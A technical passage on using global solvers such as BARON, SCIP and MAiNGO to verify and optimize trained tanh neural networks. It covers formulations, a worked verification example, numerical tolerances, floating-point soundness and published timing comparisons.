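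MAiNGO's tanh support depends on the interface. The Python package `maingopy` includes the MeLOn network models but, according to MAiNGO's repository page at RWTH Aachen, lacks MPI parallelization and the commercial subsolvers CPLEX and KNITRO. The Julia interface is more limited. According to the JuMP documentation, it supports exponentials and logarithms but does not list tanh, and it offers no reduced-space formulations, special relaxations or MPI. It also bounds any real variable without declared limits between $-10^8$ and $10^8$. If such a variable is a pre-activation $a$ in a model with exponentials, $e^{2a}$ overflows immediately. The C++ and Python interfaces are therefore better suited to the method from the 2018 paper.

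BARON, SCIP and MAiNGO use parallelism differently. BARON's `threads` setting applies mostly to subproblems and helps most on mixed-integer ones, which a tanh network does not create by itself. SCIP 10.1.0 has a command-line option for concurrent solving, which runs several copies of the solver on the same problem with different settings. The separate UG framework distributes the search tree over many processors, and MAiNGO does the same through MPI.

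BARON's free version accepts up to 10 variables, 10 constraints and 50 nonlinear operations. A full-space model with 2 inputs, 7 hidden neurons and one output uses all 10 variables if the weighted sums are written inside the activation functions instead of having their own variables. If the network is written as a nested formula with the same inputs, it could have about 25 neurons in one hidden layer, assuming BARON counts one exponential and one division per neuron.

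Published running times on networks often come from much older versions of the solvers. Schweidtmann and Mitsos, for example, used BARON 17.4.1. The Optimization Firm reports that BARON sped up by an average factor of 1.7 on the MINLPLib collection between September 2022 and January 2023, mainly through work on quadratic and integer problems. *The SCIP Optimization Suite 9.0* reports that SCIP 9.0 was 8% faster than 8.0 on nonconvex problems. Neither figure comes from tests on networks, where the gains may be smaller because both solvers still relax tanh through exponentials.

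### How far the other solvers can work in reduced space

In reduced space, the search splits only the inputs, and the relaxation contains only the inputs as variables. BARON, SCIP and Couenne can come close to splitting only the inputs, but they do not offer a relaxation in the inputs alone.

A nested formula does not change the relaxation because these solvers write it as linear inequalities, one operation at a time. The tangent to $1/(w+1)$ is a line in $w$, so the linear program needs a variable $w$. The solver could eliminate it by inserting the upper limit $w \le 0.135 + 18.154\,(a+1)$ into the tangent at $w = 18.29$, which gives

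$$r \ge 0.052 - 0.049\,a.$$

But this is only one combination of one tangent with one chord. To lose no tightness, a solver without auxiliary variables would need every such combination, and their number grows as fast as that of the tangent combinations in a single layer. MAiNGO avoids both the variables and the combinations by substituting at a single point, so its linearization is compact but loose away from that point.

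BARON users can see the expansion in the one-line statistics file that the solver writes after each run. The third field gives the number of variables in the model, and the fifth gives the number in one of BARON's internal reformulations. For a nested network, the third field stays at the number of inputs, while the fifth may be far larger.

A modeller can keep BARON's search in the inputs by using the full-space formulation and setting the branching priority of every neuron variable to zero, so that BARON never splits those variables. However, Sahinidis advises against zero priorities because they can harm performance. BARON also normally weighs variables by their violation, and the inputs appear only in linear equations, so their violations may be a poor guide to where to split. The longest-edge rule does not depend on violations and would imitate MAiNGO's search. Priorities apply only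 to variables named in the model, so they cannot directly control branching on the auxiliary variables that BARON creates.

With its default settings, SCIP comes close to combining the advantages of reduced-space and full-space models. It branches only on original variables, which in a nested model are the inputs, so the search has the low dimension of reduced space. Its linear program still contains a variable for each neuron, shared between all the places where the neuron appears. The relaxation therefore keeps the advantage of full space on deeper networks, because each neuron must have the same value everywhere. The drawbacks are larger linear programs than MAiNGO's, looser relaxations of the exponentials, and a long formula that SCIP must read before it can merge the copies of each neuron. Published tests have mostly run SCIP on full-space models, so there is little evidence on how well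 this combination works.

Writing the network as a nested formula helps Couenne less, because Couenne can still branch on the auxiliary variables. Violation transfer can make Couenne branch more often on the inputs, but it does not change the linear program.

SCIP's plugins could in principle support a full reduced-space formulation. A nonlinear handler could treat the entire network as one function of its inputs, compute McCormick relaxations and subgradients as MC++ does, and return linear inequalities in the inputs alone. SCIP would then supply only the search tree, the linear programming solver and the bound tightening, and the programmer would have to write most of what distinguishes MAiNGO.

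## Running a verification query and checking the answer

A verification run only has to settle the sign of the minimum $h^*$, so it can often end before the solver knows the minimum precisely. The answer still needs checking, because solvers accept small violations of equations and compute with rounded numbers. The steps, in order, are:

1. Apply the scaling used in training to the input box.
2. Compute an interval for every pre-activation.
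3. Search for a counterexample with a local solver.
4. If there is none, start the global solver.
5. Stop when the lower bound rises above zero or a point with $h(x) \le 0$ turns up.
6. Check the result outside the solver.

A network with one input and two tanh neurons is enough to follow all six. It computes

$$f(x) = \tanh(x) - 0.5\tanh(2x), \qquad -1 \le x \le 2,$$

and the claim is that $f(x) > -0.29$ on the whole interval, so the margin is $h(x) = f(x) + 0.29$. The answer is easy to find by hand. The derivative is $\tanh^2(2x) - \tanh^2(x)$, which is never negative, so $f$ is lowest at $x = -1$, where it is about −0.2796. The claim holds with $h^* \approx 0.0104$. Larger networks rarely allow such a shortcut, and the solver does not use it here.

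### Preparing the model

Most networks learn from inputs that the training code has shifted and rescaled. If it replaced each input $x_i$ by $(x_i - \mu_i)/s_i$, the limits of the box need the same treatment. Alternatively, the modeller can keep the original units and build the scaling into the first layer:

$$W'_{ji} = \frac{W_{ji}}{s_i}, \qquad b'_j = b_j - \sum_i \frac{W_{ji}\,\mu_i}{s_i}.$$

Any scaling of the outputs has to be undone in the last layer.

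Forgetting to scale the inputs can produce a convincing wrong answer. In the cumene plant of Schweidtmann and Mitsos, the reactor temperature must stay between 360 and 390 °C. Scaled to the range from −1 to 1, a temperature of 375 °C becomes 0. Without scaling, 375 enters the first layer, where almost any weight pushes tanh to 1 or −1. The network's output then barely changes with its inputs, and the solver may quickly prove a property of a nearly constant function. If the model writes tanh with exponentials and the weight is 1, $e^{2a} = e^{750}$ overflows, which reveals the mistake.

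A quick test is to compare the outputs of the solver model and the original network at a few hundred random inputs. This catches errors such as transposed weight matrices and weights that lost digits on export. A text file needs 17 significant decimal digits to reproduce every double-precision weight exactly, and 9 for single precision.

In the example, the pre-activations are $a_1 = x$, between −1 and 2, and $a_2 = 2x$, between −2 and 4. Applying tanh to the endpoints gives the intervals of the outputs, and the full-space model is

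$$\begin{aligned}
\min\quad & z_1 - 0.5\,z_2 + 0.29\\
\text{subject to}\quad & a_1 = x, \quad a_2 = 2x, \quad z_1 = \tanh(a_1), \quad z_2 = \tanh(a_2),\\
& -1 \le x \le 2, \quad -1 \le a_1 \le 2, \quad -2 \le a_2 \le 4,\\
& -0.7616 \le z_1 \le 0.9641, \quad -0.9641 \le z_2 \le 0.9994.
\end{aligned}$$

The last four limits are rounded outwards, so they exclude no true value. For BARON, each tanh becomes the exponential form $F_3$. With the weighted sums substituted, the input file is short:

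```
OPTIONS{
Target: 0;
CutOff: 0.001;
}

VARIABLES x, z1, z2;

LOWER_BOUNDS{
x: -1;
z1: -0.7616;
z2: -0.9641;
}

UPPER_BOUNDS{
x: 2;
z1: 0.9641;
z2: 0.9994;
}

EQUATIONS e1, e2;

e1: z1 + 2/(exp(2*x) + 1) == 1;
e2: z2 + 2/(exp(4*x) + 1) == 1;

OBJ: minimize z1 - 0.5*z2 + 0.29;
```

### Looking for a counterexample first

If the property is false, a local search may find a counterexample within seconds, and the global solver is then unnecessary. Any local solver can run this search. BARON can too, if the user sets the number of local searches with `NumLoc` and stops the run after preprocessing with `MaxIter: 0`.

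The number of starting points needed depends on the function. Sahinidis gives an example with five variables in which 1,000 local searches ended at seven different values, from 1.29 to 597. The best value came up 251 times, so ten random starts would miss it about 6% of the time. A counterexample in a small part of a network's input box can be much harder to find.

A poor starting point can also make a search stop too early. The slope of $f$ is zero at $x = 0$, although $f$ has no minimum there. A search that starts at a positive $x$ and moves downhill in small steps slows down near 0 and may stop there, with a margin of about 0.29. A search from $x = -0.5$ can continue downhill to $x = -1$, where the margin is 0.0104. Neither search finds a counterexample, so deciding the query still requires the global solver.

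### When the run can stop

Let $L$ be the solver's lower bound on $h^*$ and $U$ the smallest margin it has found. If $L > 0$, the property holds. If $U \le 0$ and evaluating the original network at the point where the solver found $U$ also gives a nonpositive margin, the property fails. As long as $L \le 0 < U$, the query is open.

An optimizer has more to do than a verifier, because it must find a point close to the minimum and prove that no other point is better by more than the tolerance. It discards boxes by comparing them with its best known value, which it has to find and keep improving, whereas in verification the threshold is zero from the start. Zhou, Chen and colleagues (2026) had to deal with this difference in *GEAR*, which adapts methods from neural network verification to general optimization.

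In the example, the tanh envelopes give $f \ge -0.2987$ on the whole box, which immediately proves the claim $f > -0.30$, although the optimality gap is still 0.019. The first evaluation, at $x = -1$, disproves the claim $f > -0.27$ before the solver has built any relaxation. Only thresholds between about −0.2987 and −0.2796 require further work.

Because the threshold is fixed, the order in which the solver processes boxes hardly matters unless there is a counterexample to find. If the property is true, the solver must either find a positive lower bound for each box or split it, regardless of the results on other boxes.

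A run that hits its time limit can still prove the property. Sahinidis notes that BARON's lower bound remains valid in that case, so a positive bound is enough for a proof. BARON's default limit is only 500 seconds.

The solvers need different settings to stop early. In BARON, `Target: 0` lets the search end once it finds a margin of zero or less. `CutOff` makes it ignore regions where the objective is worse than a given value. According to the manual, BARON reports infeasibility if the cutoff is below the true minimum. For verification, this is the desired result. With the cutoff of 0.001 in the file above, it means that the margin exceeds 0.001 everywhere, up to numerical error. If BARON returns a minimum between 0 and 0.001, the property may hold, but with a smaller margin than the user asked for.

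Witte's *Release version v0.6.0* (2023) lists a target lower bound and a target upper bound among MAiNGO's settings, and reaching either one ends the run. Both targets should be zero, or the lower-bound target slightly above zero. According to RWTH Aachen's *MAiNGO Settings*, users of the C++ and Python interfaces can change settings with `set_option` or read them from a file.

The constraint form of the query works with any of the four solvers and stops at the first point the solver accepts as feasible. But when the solver proves the property, it reports only that the problem is infeasible and gives no lower bound on the margin by which the property holds.

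### The example, box by box

The following search checks the claim $f > -0.29$ with the tanh envelopes and midpoint bisection. All values refer to $f$, so a box is finished when its lower bound exceeds −0.29.

| Box | Bound from interval arithmetic | Bound from envelopes | True minimum | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 to 2 | −1.261 | −0.2987 | −0.2796 | Split at 0.5 |
| 0.5 to 2 | −0.038 | 0.0783 | 0.0813 | Discard |
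| −1 to 0.5 | −1.142 | −0.2987 | −0.2796 | Split at −0.25 |
| −0.25 to 0.5 | −0.626 | −0.0139 | −0.0139 | Discard |
| −1 to −0.25 | −0.531 | −0.2796 | −0.2796 | Discard |

The first split does not raise the lower bound on the left half. On the whole box, the relaxation reaches its minimum at $x \approx -0.77$. The bound on the first neuron is exact there, at −0.647, but the second neuron's upper bound is −0.696 while its true value is −0.912. That upper bound lies on the tangent line from the left end of the interval, and this line does not change when the right end moves from 2 to 0.5.

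The second split works because both pre-activations are negative on the box from −1 to −0.25. The upper bound on the second neuron is then a chord, which lies much closer to the curve than the earlier line. The relaxation now reaches its minimum at $x = -1$, where both envelopes are exact. This minimum equals the true minimum, so in this case an optimizer would finish at the same moment.

Weaker relaxations need more boxes. Interval arithmetic alone, without bound tightening, also proves the claim but takes eight splits instead of two. A solver that uses one linear function per box, touching the relaxation at the centre as MAiNGO did in 2018, starts from a bound of −0.53 and needs four splits. If the model uses the exponentials from the BARON file, even their full curved relaxation gives a bound of only about −1.25 on the whole box, hardly better than interval arithmetic.

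Bound tightening can make both splits unnecessary. The relaxation on the whole box equals −0.2893 at $x = -0.93$ and −0.2891 at $x = 0.5$. It is convex and reaches its minimum between these points, so it stays above −0.29 outside them. Any counterexample must therefore lie between −0.93 and 0.5. New envelopes on this smaller box give a lower bound of −0.268, which proves the claim.

The same step helps an optimizer much less, because the optimizer must keep every region that could contain a value below the best one known, −0.2796 at $x = -1$. That leaves the box from −1 to about 0.55, where the lower bound is still −0.2987.

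### Signs that a run has gone wrong

If bounds are missing, BARON can appear to have proved a result when it has not. When it cannot bound an expression, it chooses bounds itself and continues. In an example in the manual, 13 bounds were missing, yet the log ended with matching lower and upper bounds on the objective, 100% progress and the words "Normal completion". The only sign that global optimality was not guaranteed was an additional message. Adding a finite upper bound on one variable fixed the model. In a verification query, every neuron has finite bounds if the inputs do, so this warning probably means that the modelling tool dropped some input bounds when it wrote the file.

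Intervals that are finite but far too wide slow the run without making the answer wrong. One sign of this is a first lower bound close to the one interval arithmetic gives. Sahinidis rates tighter variable bounds above every algorithmic option, and says that setting limits of $\pm 10^{10}$ "to be safe" is a common cause of slow convergence.

Overflow in an exponential usually ends the run with an error message, as it did in MAiNGO for Schweidtmann and Mitsos. The remedies are to correct the scaling, declare the range of every neuron output, or use a solver with tanh envelopes.

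A lower bound that never moves is harder to interpret, because the solver still appears to be working. On the cumene plant problem, BARON processed more than 110,000 boxes with each of the four exponential formulas without improving its initial lower bound. Sahinidis advises that a longer time limit alone is unlikely to help when the gap is large. He suggests tightening the variable bounds first, then setting a cutoff or target, then rescaling the model. For a network query, the cutoff takes no extra work to find, and it lets BARON tighten bounds from the first box. MAiNGO users can also change where the solver linearizes the relaxation, let it tighten intermediate intervals with subgradients, or have it add auxiliary variables for repeated terms.

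BARON has a separate status for numerically sensitive problems, in which the objective varies strongly among points that violate the constraints by less than the tolerance. A network with large weights can lead to such a problem. In that case, neither a verdict that the property holds nor a verdict that it is violated should be accepted without a further check.

### Points that satisfy the equations only approximately

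In full space, a solver accepts a point if every equation holds to within a tolerance, by default $10^{-6}$ in BARON. The neuron values it reports can therefore differ slightly from those the network would compute.

The claim $f > -0.279581$ is true, but with a margin of only $6 \times 10^{-7}$. At $x = -1$, the solver may accept a $z_1$ that is $10^{-6}$ too low and a $z_2$ that is $10^{-6}$ too high. These errors lower the margin by $1.5 \times 10^{-6}$, which makes it negative, so the solver reports a false counterexample.

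In deeper networks the errors grow from layer to layer. Let $\rho$ be the largest error in a weighted sum, $\tau$ the largest error in an activation equation, and $\|W^{(k)}\|_\infty$ the largest sum of absolute weights entering one neuron of layer $k$. The error $e_k$ in the outputs of that layer then satisfies

$$e_k \le \lambda\big(\|W^{(k)}\|_\infty\, e_{k-1} + \rho\big) + \tau, \qquad e_0 = 0,$$

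where $\lambda$ is the steepest slope of the activation, 1 for tanh and 1/4 for the sigmoid. Take three hidden layers of tanh neurons with absolute weights that sum to 10 at each neuron, including the output. If every equation is off by $10^{-6}$, the bounds on the errors are $2 \times 10^{-6}$, $2.2 \times 10^{-5}$ and $2.2 \times 10^{-4}$, and the output can be wrong by 0.0022. This is more than 2,000 times the tolerance.

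A reported counterexample can be checked by running the original network on the solver's inputs, ignoring its neuron values. The run should use the precision and hardware that the network will use in practice. BARON's tolerance also applies to variable limits, so an input may lie slightly outside the box and should be moved to the nearest limit before the run. If the resulting margin is zero or negative, the property fails for the network as used, regardless of how the solver found the point.

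If the margin is positive, the query is unresolved. A local search from the rejected point may find a real violation nearby. If the search finds none, the solver needs a smaller tolerance or a reduced-space model, which has no network equations to violate.

Feasibility tolerances are less of a problem for proofs. They enlarge the set of points the solver has to consider, and a lower bound over the larger set also holds for the original one. According to Bongartz and colleagues, when MAiNGO reports infeasibility, it has shown that no point satisfies the constraints even within the tolerance. For the constraint $h \le 0$ with a tolerance of $10^{-6}$, this would mean that the margin $h$ exceeds $10^{-6}$ everywhere.

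The optimality tolerance causes a different problem. With a margin of $6 \times 10^{-7}$ and BARON's default tolerance of $10^{-6}$, the solver may stop at $U = 6 \times 10^{-7}$ and $L = -3 \times 10^{-7}$. The reported minimum is positive, but nothing has been proved because the lower bound is negative, so the lower bound is the number to check rather than the objective value. BARON accepts tolerances down to $10^{-12}$, although rounding errors in its linear programs may matter before the tolerance gets that small.

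### What floating-point arithmetic does to the guarantee

The mathematics of branch-and-bound assumes exact real numbers, but computers round almost every result. This affects the solver and the network separately.

A rounding error in the solver can lead to a false proof by raising a lower bound above its true value or cutting a good point out of a box. Such errors are usually tiny, but badly scaled linear programs can magnify them, and Wilhelm and colleagues saw three solvers reject feasible sigmoid problems for this reason. BARON also eliminates any box smaller than $10^{-8}$ by default, whatever its lower bound. These effects are unlikely to change the verdict when the margin is 0.01, but they could easily change it when the margin is $10^{-8}$.

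A deployed network only approximates the formula that the solver analyses. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) argues that bounds on the full-precision model may not hold for the deployed network, because the result of a floating-point sum depends on the order of its terms. In single precision, adding 1 to 16,777,216 gives 16,777,216. Summing 16,777,216, 1 and −16,777,216 in that order therefore gives 0, but adding the two large terms first gives 1. A tanh neuron with these inputs would output 0 in the first case and about 0.76 in the second. Real weights are seldom this extreme, but different processors may still return slightly different outputs for the same network.

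Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that such differences can be exploited. For a pretrained network, they searched for inputs that contradicted robustness claims by a complete verifier, one that in theory always reaches the right answer. They also constructed a network that made an incomplete verifier give wrong results. They concluded that a verifier must model the rounding in both the network and its own computations, either accurately or conservatively. BARON, SCIP, Couenne and MAiNGO do not do this for a sigmoid or tanh network. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (2026) addresses the problem for a different kind of certificate, based on how fast a network's output can change.

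The formula for $e_k$ can also estimate the effect of rounding on the network. In a sum of $n$ terms, the error is at most about $n u S$, where $S$ is the sum of the terms' absolute values and $u$ is the relative rounding error, $6 \times 10^{-8}$ in single precision. In the earlier network with 20 neurons per layer, $S$ is at most 10 if inputs lie between −1 and 1 and the weight sums of 10 include the biases. Each weighted sum can then be off by about $1.25 \times 10^{-5}$, and the output by about 0.014. In double precision, the output error is below $10^{-10}$. These are worst cases, and actual errors are usually far smaller because many rounding errors cancel. Still, a proved margin of 0.005 does not strictly guarantee the property for the single-precision version of this network.

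### Checking a proof

The easiest way to guard against numerical errors is to prove a stronger bound than the property requires. If $E$ bounds the rounding error of the network in use, the solver should prove $h > \delta$, with $\delta$ larger than $E$ plus an allowance for the solver's own errors. The cutoff of 0.001 in the BARON file does this for the example, and it is well below the true minimum of 0.0104. If the solver proves $h > 0$ but not $h > \delta$, the verdict should be "undecided".

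Running a query with a known answer can expose a mistake in the model or a bug in the solver, which a safety margin cannot protect against. In the example, $f(-1) \approx -0.2796$ refutes the claim $f > -0.27$, so the same model with this threshold must produce a counterexample. If the solver reports infeasibility instead, its proof of the original claim cannot be trusted either. This test matters most for the cutoff and constraint forms, where a numerical failure and a proof can produce the same message. Running the query in a second solver, or in the other formulation, gives further assurance.

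For a rigorous proof, the bounds have to be recomputed with outward rounding, which rounds every lower limit down and every upper limit up. The exact value then always lies between them. For the example, this takes nine boxes, the ones that remain after the eight splits with interval arithmetic. The hardest runs from −1 to −0.90625. To four decimals, rounded outwards, $\tanh(x)$ is at least −0.7616 there and $\tanh(2x)$ at most −0.9480, so

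$$f(x) \ge -0.7616 + 0.4740 = -0.2876 > -0.29.$$

The other eight boxes have larger margins. This proof doesn't depend on the solver, but plain interval arithmetic would need far too many boxes for most networks with several inputs.

A checker could instead reuse the solver's linear programs. Zhou and colleagues rely on the fact that any nonnegative multipliers for the constraints give a valid lower bound, even if they are not optimal. If the relaxation on a box with limits $\underline v_j \le v_j \le \overline v_j$ minimizes $a_0^\top v + c_0$ subject to $Av + c \le 0$, then for every $\lambda \ge 0$

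$$L(\lambda) = c_0 + c^\top\lambda + \sum_j \min\big\{a_j(\lambda)\,\underline v_j,\; a_j(\lambda)\,\overline v_j\big\}, \qquad a(\lambda) = a_0 + A^\top\lambda,$$

is a lower bound. The checker can take the linear programming solver's approximate multipliers, set any negative ones to zero, and evaluate this formula with outward rounding. An inaccurate multiplier then weakens the bound but cannot invalidate it. The tangents and chords in $A$ and $c$ need outward rounding as well, and the checker must have the linear program for every discarded box along with proof that the boxes cover the whole input region. Ordinary solver logs do not contain this information, so this check is mainly an option for people who can modify the solver.

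It should at least be possible to repeat the run. BARON's `MaxTime` limit can stop the search at a different box when the machine is busy, whereas `MaxWork` limits a deterministic measure of effort. Sahinidis recommends using `MaxWork` with one thread, a fixed random seed, and the same BARON version and subsolvers. Even then, rounding differences between processors can change the search path.

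## Measured running times of MAiNGO and BARON on trained networks

The 2018 preprint by Schweidtmann and Mitsos, published in a journal in 2019, gives the most detailed timings of global solvers on trained tanh networks. MAiNGO, working in reduced space with the tanh envelopes, solved three of their four problems in less than half a second each. BARON took between 0.44 and 25 seconds on the same three with the best exponential formula for each problem, but was still running after 28 hours with some of the other formulas. Neither solver finished the fourth problem.

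BARON received the full-space formulation and had to relax exponentials, while MAiNGO's best runs used the reduced-space formulation and envelopes. Schweidtmann and Mitsos also belong to the group that develops MAiNGO. However, their results include enough comparisons between MAiNGO runs to estimate the effects of some of these differences separately.

### The four problems

The peaks function is a standard test function with two inputs and several local minima. Schweidtmann and Mitsos sampled it at 500 points with both inputs between −3 and 3, trained networks of different sizes, and kept the one with the lowest test error, which has 47 neurons in one hidden layer. The network's global minimum is −6.563 and the function's is −6.551, so the training error is far larger than the solver tolerance of 0.0001.

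The fermentation network predicts how much gluconic acid a process makes from given amounts of glucose, biomass and dissolved oxygen. The task is to maximize the yield. Earlier researchers ran hundreds of randomized searches on a network with the same structure and training data, and even their three best runs gave different answers. Schweidtmann and Mitsos's deterministic runs all reached the same optimum, a yield of 99.94%.

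In the compressor problem, a large and a small compressor share a stream of air, and the solver chooses the split that uses the least power. Each compressor has its own network, with two hidden layers of 10 neurons, which predicts the energy needed per kilogram of air. The best split sends 68.3% of the air through the large compressor and uses 6.20 MW. That is about 6% less than the plant would need with the large compressor at its most efficient operating point.

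The cumene problem is the hardest. Fourteen networks approximate a simulated chemical plant with a reactor, two distillation columns and several recycle streams. The solver chooses five operating settings to maximize profit while keeping the product at least 99.9% pure.

All runs used one thread of a 2.6 GHz Xeon processor. A run ended when the optimality gap fell below 0.0001 or after 100,000 seconds, about 28 hours. The table gives the times in seconds. "Limit" means the run reached 100,000 seconds, and "overflow" means it crashed because an exponential became too large.

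| Solver and formulation | Tanh as | Peaks | Fermentation | Compressors | Cumene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BARON, full space | $F_1$ | 1,727.29 | 14.38 | limit | limit |
| | $F_2$ | 387.44 | 0.44 | 25.02 | limit |
| | $F_3$ | 21.08 | 0.56 | limit | limit |
| | $F_4$ | limit | 0.48 | limit | limit |
| MAiNGO, full space | $F_1$ to $F_4$ | overflow | overflow | overflow | not run |
| | envelopes | 84.19 | 0.59 | limit | not run |
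| MAiNGO, reduced space | $F_1$ | 18.61 | 1,100.43 | overflow | overflow |
| | $F_2$ | 23.06 | 13,969.50 | overflow | overflow |
| | $F_3$ | 0.73 | 0.91 | 0.34 | limit |
| | $F_4$ | 10.50 | 11.50 | overflow | overflow |
| | envelopes | 0.44 | 0.11 | 0.23 | limit |

The full-space models have between 13 and 794 variables, the reduced-space models at most 5.

### How close the unfinished runs came

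Some of the runs that reached the limit would still have answered most verification queries. With $F_4$ on the peaks function, BARON ended with a gap of 0.0003, so its lower bound was about −6.5633. That bound proves, for example, that the network's output stays above −6.57.

BARON's compressor runs with $F_3$ and $F_4$ ended with gaps of 0.6 and 0.8, compared with a tolerance of 0.0001. These gaps are probably small relative to the objective value. MINLPLib, a public library of optimization problems, has a copy of the model, *ann_compressor_exp* (2021), whose optimum is 22,331.9, or 6.20 MW in megajoules per hour. If the 2018 runs used the same units, the gap of 0.6 is only 0.003% of the optimum, so BARON had nearly solved the problem with $F_3$, but the tolerance required an accuracy of about five parts in a billion.

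With $F_1$, the gap was still above $3 \times 10^8$, so BARON had no useful lower bound. MAiNGO's full-space run ended with a gap of 181, or 0.8% in the same units.

No run came close to closing the gap on the cumene problem. BARON reported a gap of $10^{20}$ with every formula, which in practice means it had no lower bound. MAiNGO reached a gap of $10^{11}$ with $F_3$ and $8 \times 10^{10}$ with the envelopes. When MAiNGO took its upper bounds from the centres of the boxes instead of from local searches, the gap fell to $10^5$. Schweidtmann and Mitsos suspect that the relaxations become too weak when propagated through so many networks and equations.

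In *Nonconvex Robust Optimization for Process Design with Artificial Neural Networks Embedded*, González, Adeogun and colleagues (2026) used a newer algorithm to optimize a cumene process with embedded networks to the tolerance they had set. The algorithm combines spatial branch-and-bound with a search for prediction errors that would violate a constraint, and it adds cutting planes against the errors it finds. They required the constraints to hold for all prediction errors in a given set, so their problem differs from the 2018 one, and their result doesn't show how long the original would take today.

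### Full space against reduced space in MAiNGO

The cleanest test of the formulation compares MAiNGO's running times in reduced space and full space, with envelopes used in both. Reduced space was 191 times faster on the peaks function and 5.4 times faster on the fermentation problem. On the compressor problem it was more than 400,000 times faster, but the exact ratio is unknown because the full-space run never finished.

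The number of boxes shows that the speed-up did not always come from a shorter search.

| Problem | Full space, envelopes | Reduced space, $F_3$ | Reduced space, envelopes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peaks | 1 | 933 | 207 |
| Fermentation | 157 | 789 | 57 |
| Compressors | 846,124, unfinished | 171 | 81 |
| Cumene | not run | 4,772,133, unfinished | 5,683,103, unfinished |

On the peaks function, the full-space run needed one box, probably because MAiNGO could tighten the interval of every neuron and close the gap before splitting anything. But that box took 84 seconds. The reduced-space run was faster because its subproblems were so small that it processed 207 boxes at about 2 milliseconds each.

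On the compressor problem, the reduced-space search needed fewer boxes and less time per box. A full-space box took about 40 times as long as a reduced-space box, and the full-space search had not finished after 846,124 boxes. The reduced-space search had only one variable to split, the share of air that goes to the large compressor.

The factor of 400,000 probably overstates how weak the full-space formulation is in general. MAiNGO's longest-edge branching rule is poorly suited to 97 variables, and the solver used only one linearization point per box. BARON, which has more elaborate rules for branching and adding cuts, solved the same full-space problem in 25 seconds with $F_2$. On the peaks function in full space, BARON with $F_3$ was four times as fast as MAiNGO, even though MAiNGO had the tighter relaxation of tanh.

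### Envelopes against exponentials in reduced space

In reduced space, replacing $F_3$ with the envelopes made MAiNGO 1.7 times faster on the peaks function, 8.3 times faster on the fermentation problem and 1.5 times faster on the compressor problem. The number of boxes fell by factors of 4.5, 13.8 and 2.1. Running time fell by less than the number of boxes, partly because the envelopes take longer to compute and partly because the solver's startup time matters in runs this short. On the random sigmoid networks of Wilhelm and colleagues, envelopes made the reduced-space solver EAGO 3.8 times faster on average, which is in the same range.

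A badly chosen exponential formula increases the running time much more than switching from envelopes to $F_3$ does. On the fermentation problem, MAiNGO took less than a second with $F_3$ but almost four hours with $F_2$. Schweidtmann and Mitsos call the times for $F_1$ and $F_2$ unexpectedly large. The weights in MINLPLib's *ann_fermentation_exp* (2021) suggest an explanation.

The network in that model has only two hidden neurons. After scaling, each of the three inputs lies between −1 and 1, and the first neuron has the pre-activation

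$$a = 101.2 + 24.4\,x_1 + 22.0\,x_2 - 147.9\,x_3,$$

which ranges from about −93 to 296. At the upper end, $e^{2a}$ is about $10^{257}$, just small enough for double precision. Interval arithmetic on this range gives the following limits for a function whose values really lie between −1 and 1.

| Formula | Largest magnitude from interval arithmetic | MAiNGO, reduced space |
|---|---|---|
| $F_3$ | 1 | 0.91 s |
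| $F_4$ | $10^{81}$ | 11.50 s |
| $F_1$ | $10^{169}$ | 1,100.43 s |
| $F_2$ | $10^{257}$ | 13,969.50 s |

The running times rise in the same order as the limits. The box counts don't follow that order exactly, since $F_1$ needed 61 million boxes and $F_2$ needed 49 million, but both needed far more than $F_4$ (11,021) and $F_3$ (789). One large weight in a network with two hidden neurons was enough to make a poorly chosen formula thousands of times slower than a good one. A modeller can find such a weight before the run by computing the pre-activation intervals.

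### MAiNGO against BARON

With each solver in its best configuration, MAiNGO was 48 times as fast as BARON on the peaks function, 4 times as fast on the fermentation problem and 109 times as fast on the compressor problem. These ratios combine the effects of the formulation, the relaxation of tanh and all other differences between the two programs.

When both solvers use the same exponential formula, the envelopes no longer give an advantage, and which solver is faster depends on the problem. On the fermentation problem, BARON was faster with all four formulas. It took 0.56 seconds with $F_3$, compared with 0.91 for MAiNGO, and 0.44 seconds with $F_2$, compared with almost four hours. On the peaks function, MAiNGO was faster with all four formulas, by a factor of 29 with $F_3$. On the compressor problem, MAiNGO took 0.34 seconds with $F_3$ while BARON reached the time limit, but with $F_2$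 BARON finished and MAiNGO crashed.

The tightness of a formula's McCormick relaxation did not predict how well BARON performed with it. $F_2$ has one of the loosest relaxations, yet it was the only formula with which BARON solved the compressor problem. BARON builds its relaxation differently, and it may also simplify the four formulas in different ways before the search starts. When a BARON run stalls, $F_2$ is therefore worth trying as well as $F_3$.

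Schweidtmann and Mitsos call the comparison difficult because BARON has no tanh function. They did not run BARON on the nested reduced-space formula, so one cannot tell from their data how much of BARON's disadvantage came from the full-space model. They also knew MAiNGO's settings well and switched on newly developed heuristics for tightening its relaxations.

Wilhelm and colleagues compared the solvers on more equal terms. Their SCIP models contained only the inputs and one extra variable for the objective, and BARON presumably received the inputs alone, since it accepts a nonlinear objective directly. On these models, the average times for sigmoid networks were much closer together. BARON was 2.7 times as fast as EAGO when both used the same formula for the sigmoid, but EAGO was 1.4 times as fast as BARON when it used envelopes.

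The number of problems solved within the 15-minute limit gives a similar picture.

| Activation, 100 networks each | EAGO, envelopes | EAGO, formula | BARON | SCIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 96 | 94 | 94 | 91 |
| SiLU | 91 | 78 | 87 | 64 |
| Softplus | 93 | 88 | 92 | 85 |

For the sigmoid, EAGO with envelopes failed to solve four problems, all because it falsely reported them infeasible. BARON ran out of time on two problems and SCIP on four. BARON had the shortest average time only on softplus, at 1.36 seconds against 2.43 for EAGO with envelopes. Wilhelm and colleagues suggest that BARON recognized before the search that softplus is convex.

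The random weights in these networks lay between −1 and 1, so the pre-activations stayed small. On a trained network with weights like those in the fermentation model, the choice of formula could matter much more. Wilhelm and colleagues also wanted to test trained networks, but hardly any had been published with their weights.

### Wider networks

To see how the times grow with network size, Schweidtmann and Mitsos trained more networks on the peaks function, this time on 2,000 sample points. In the first series they varied the single hidden layer from 40 to 700 neurons. MAiNGO's time in reduced space rose steadily with the number of neurons, both with the envelopes and with $F_3$. With the envelopes, it stayed under 10 seconds even for 700 neurons. In full space MAiNGO was the slowest of all, and they stopped testing it at 100 neurons.

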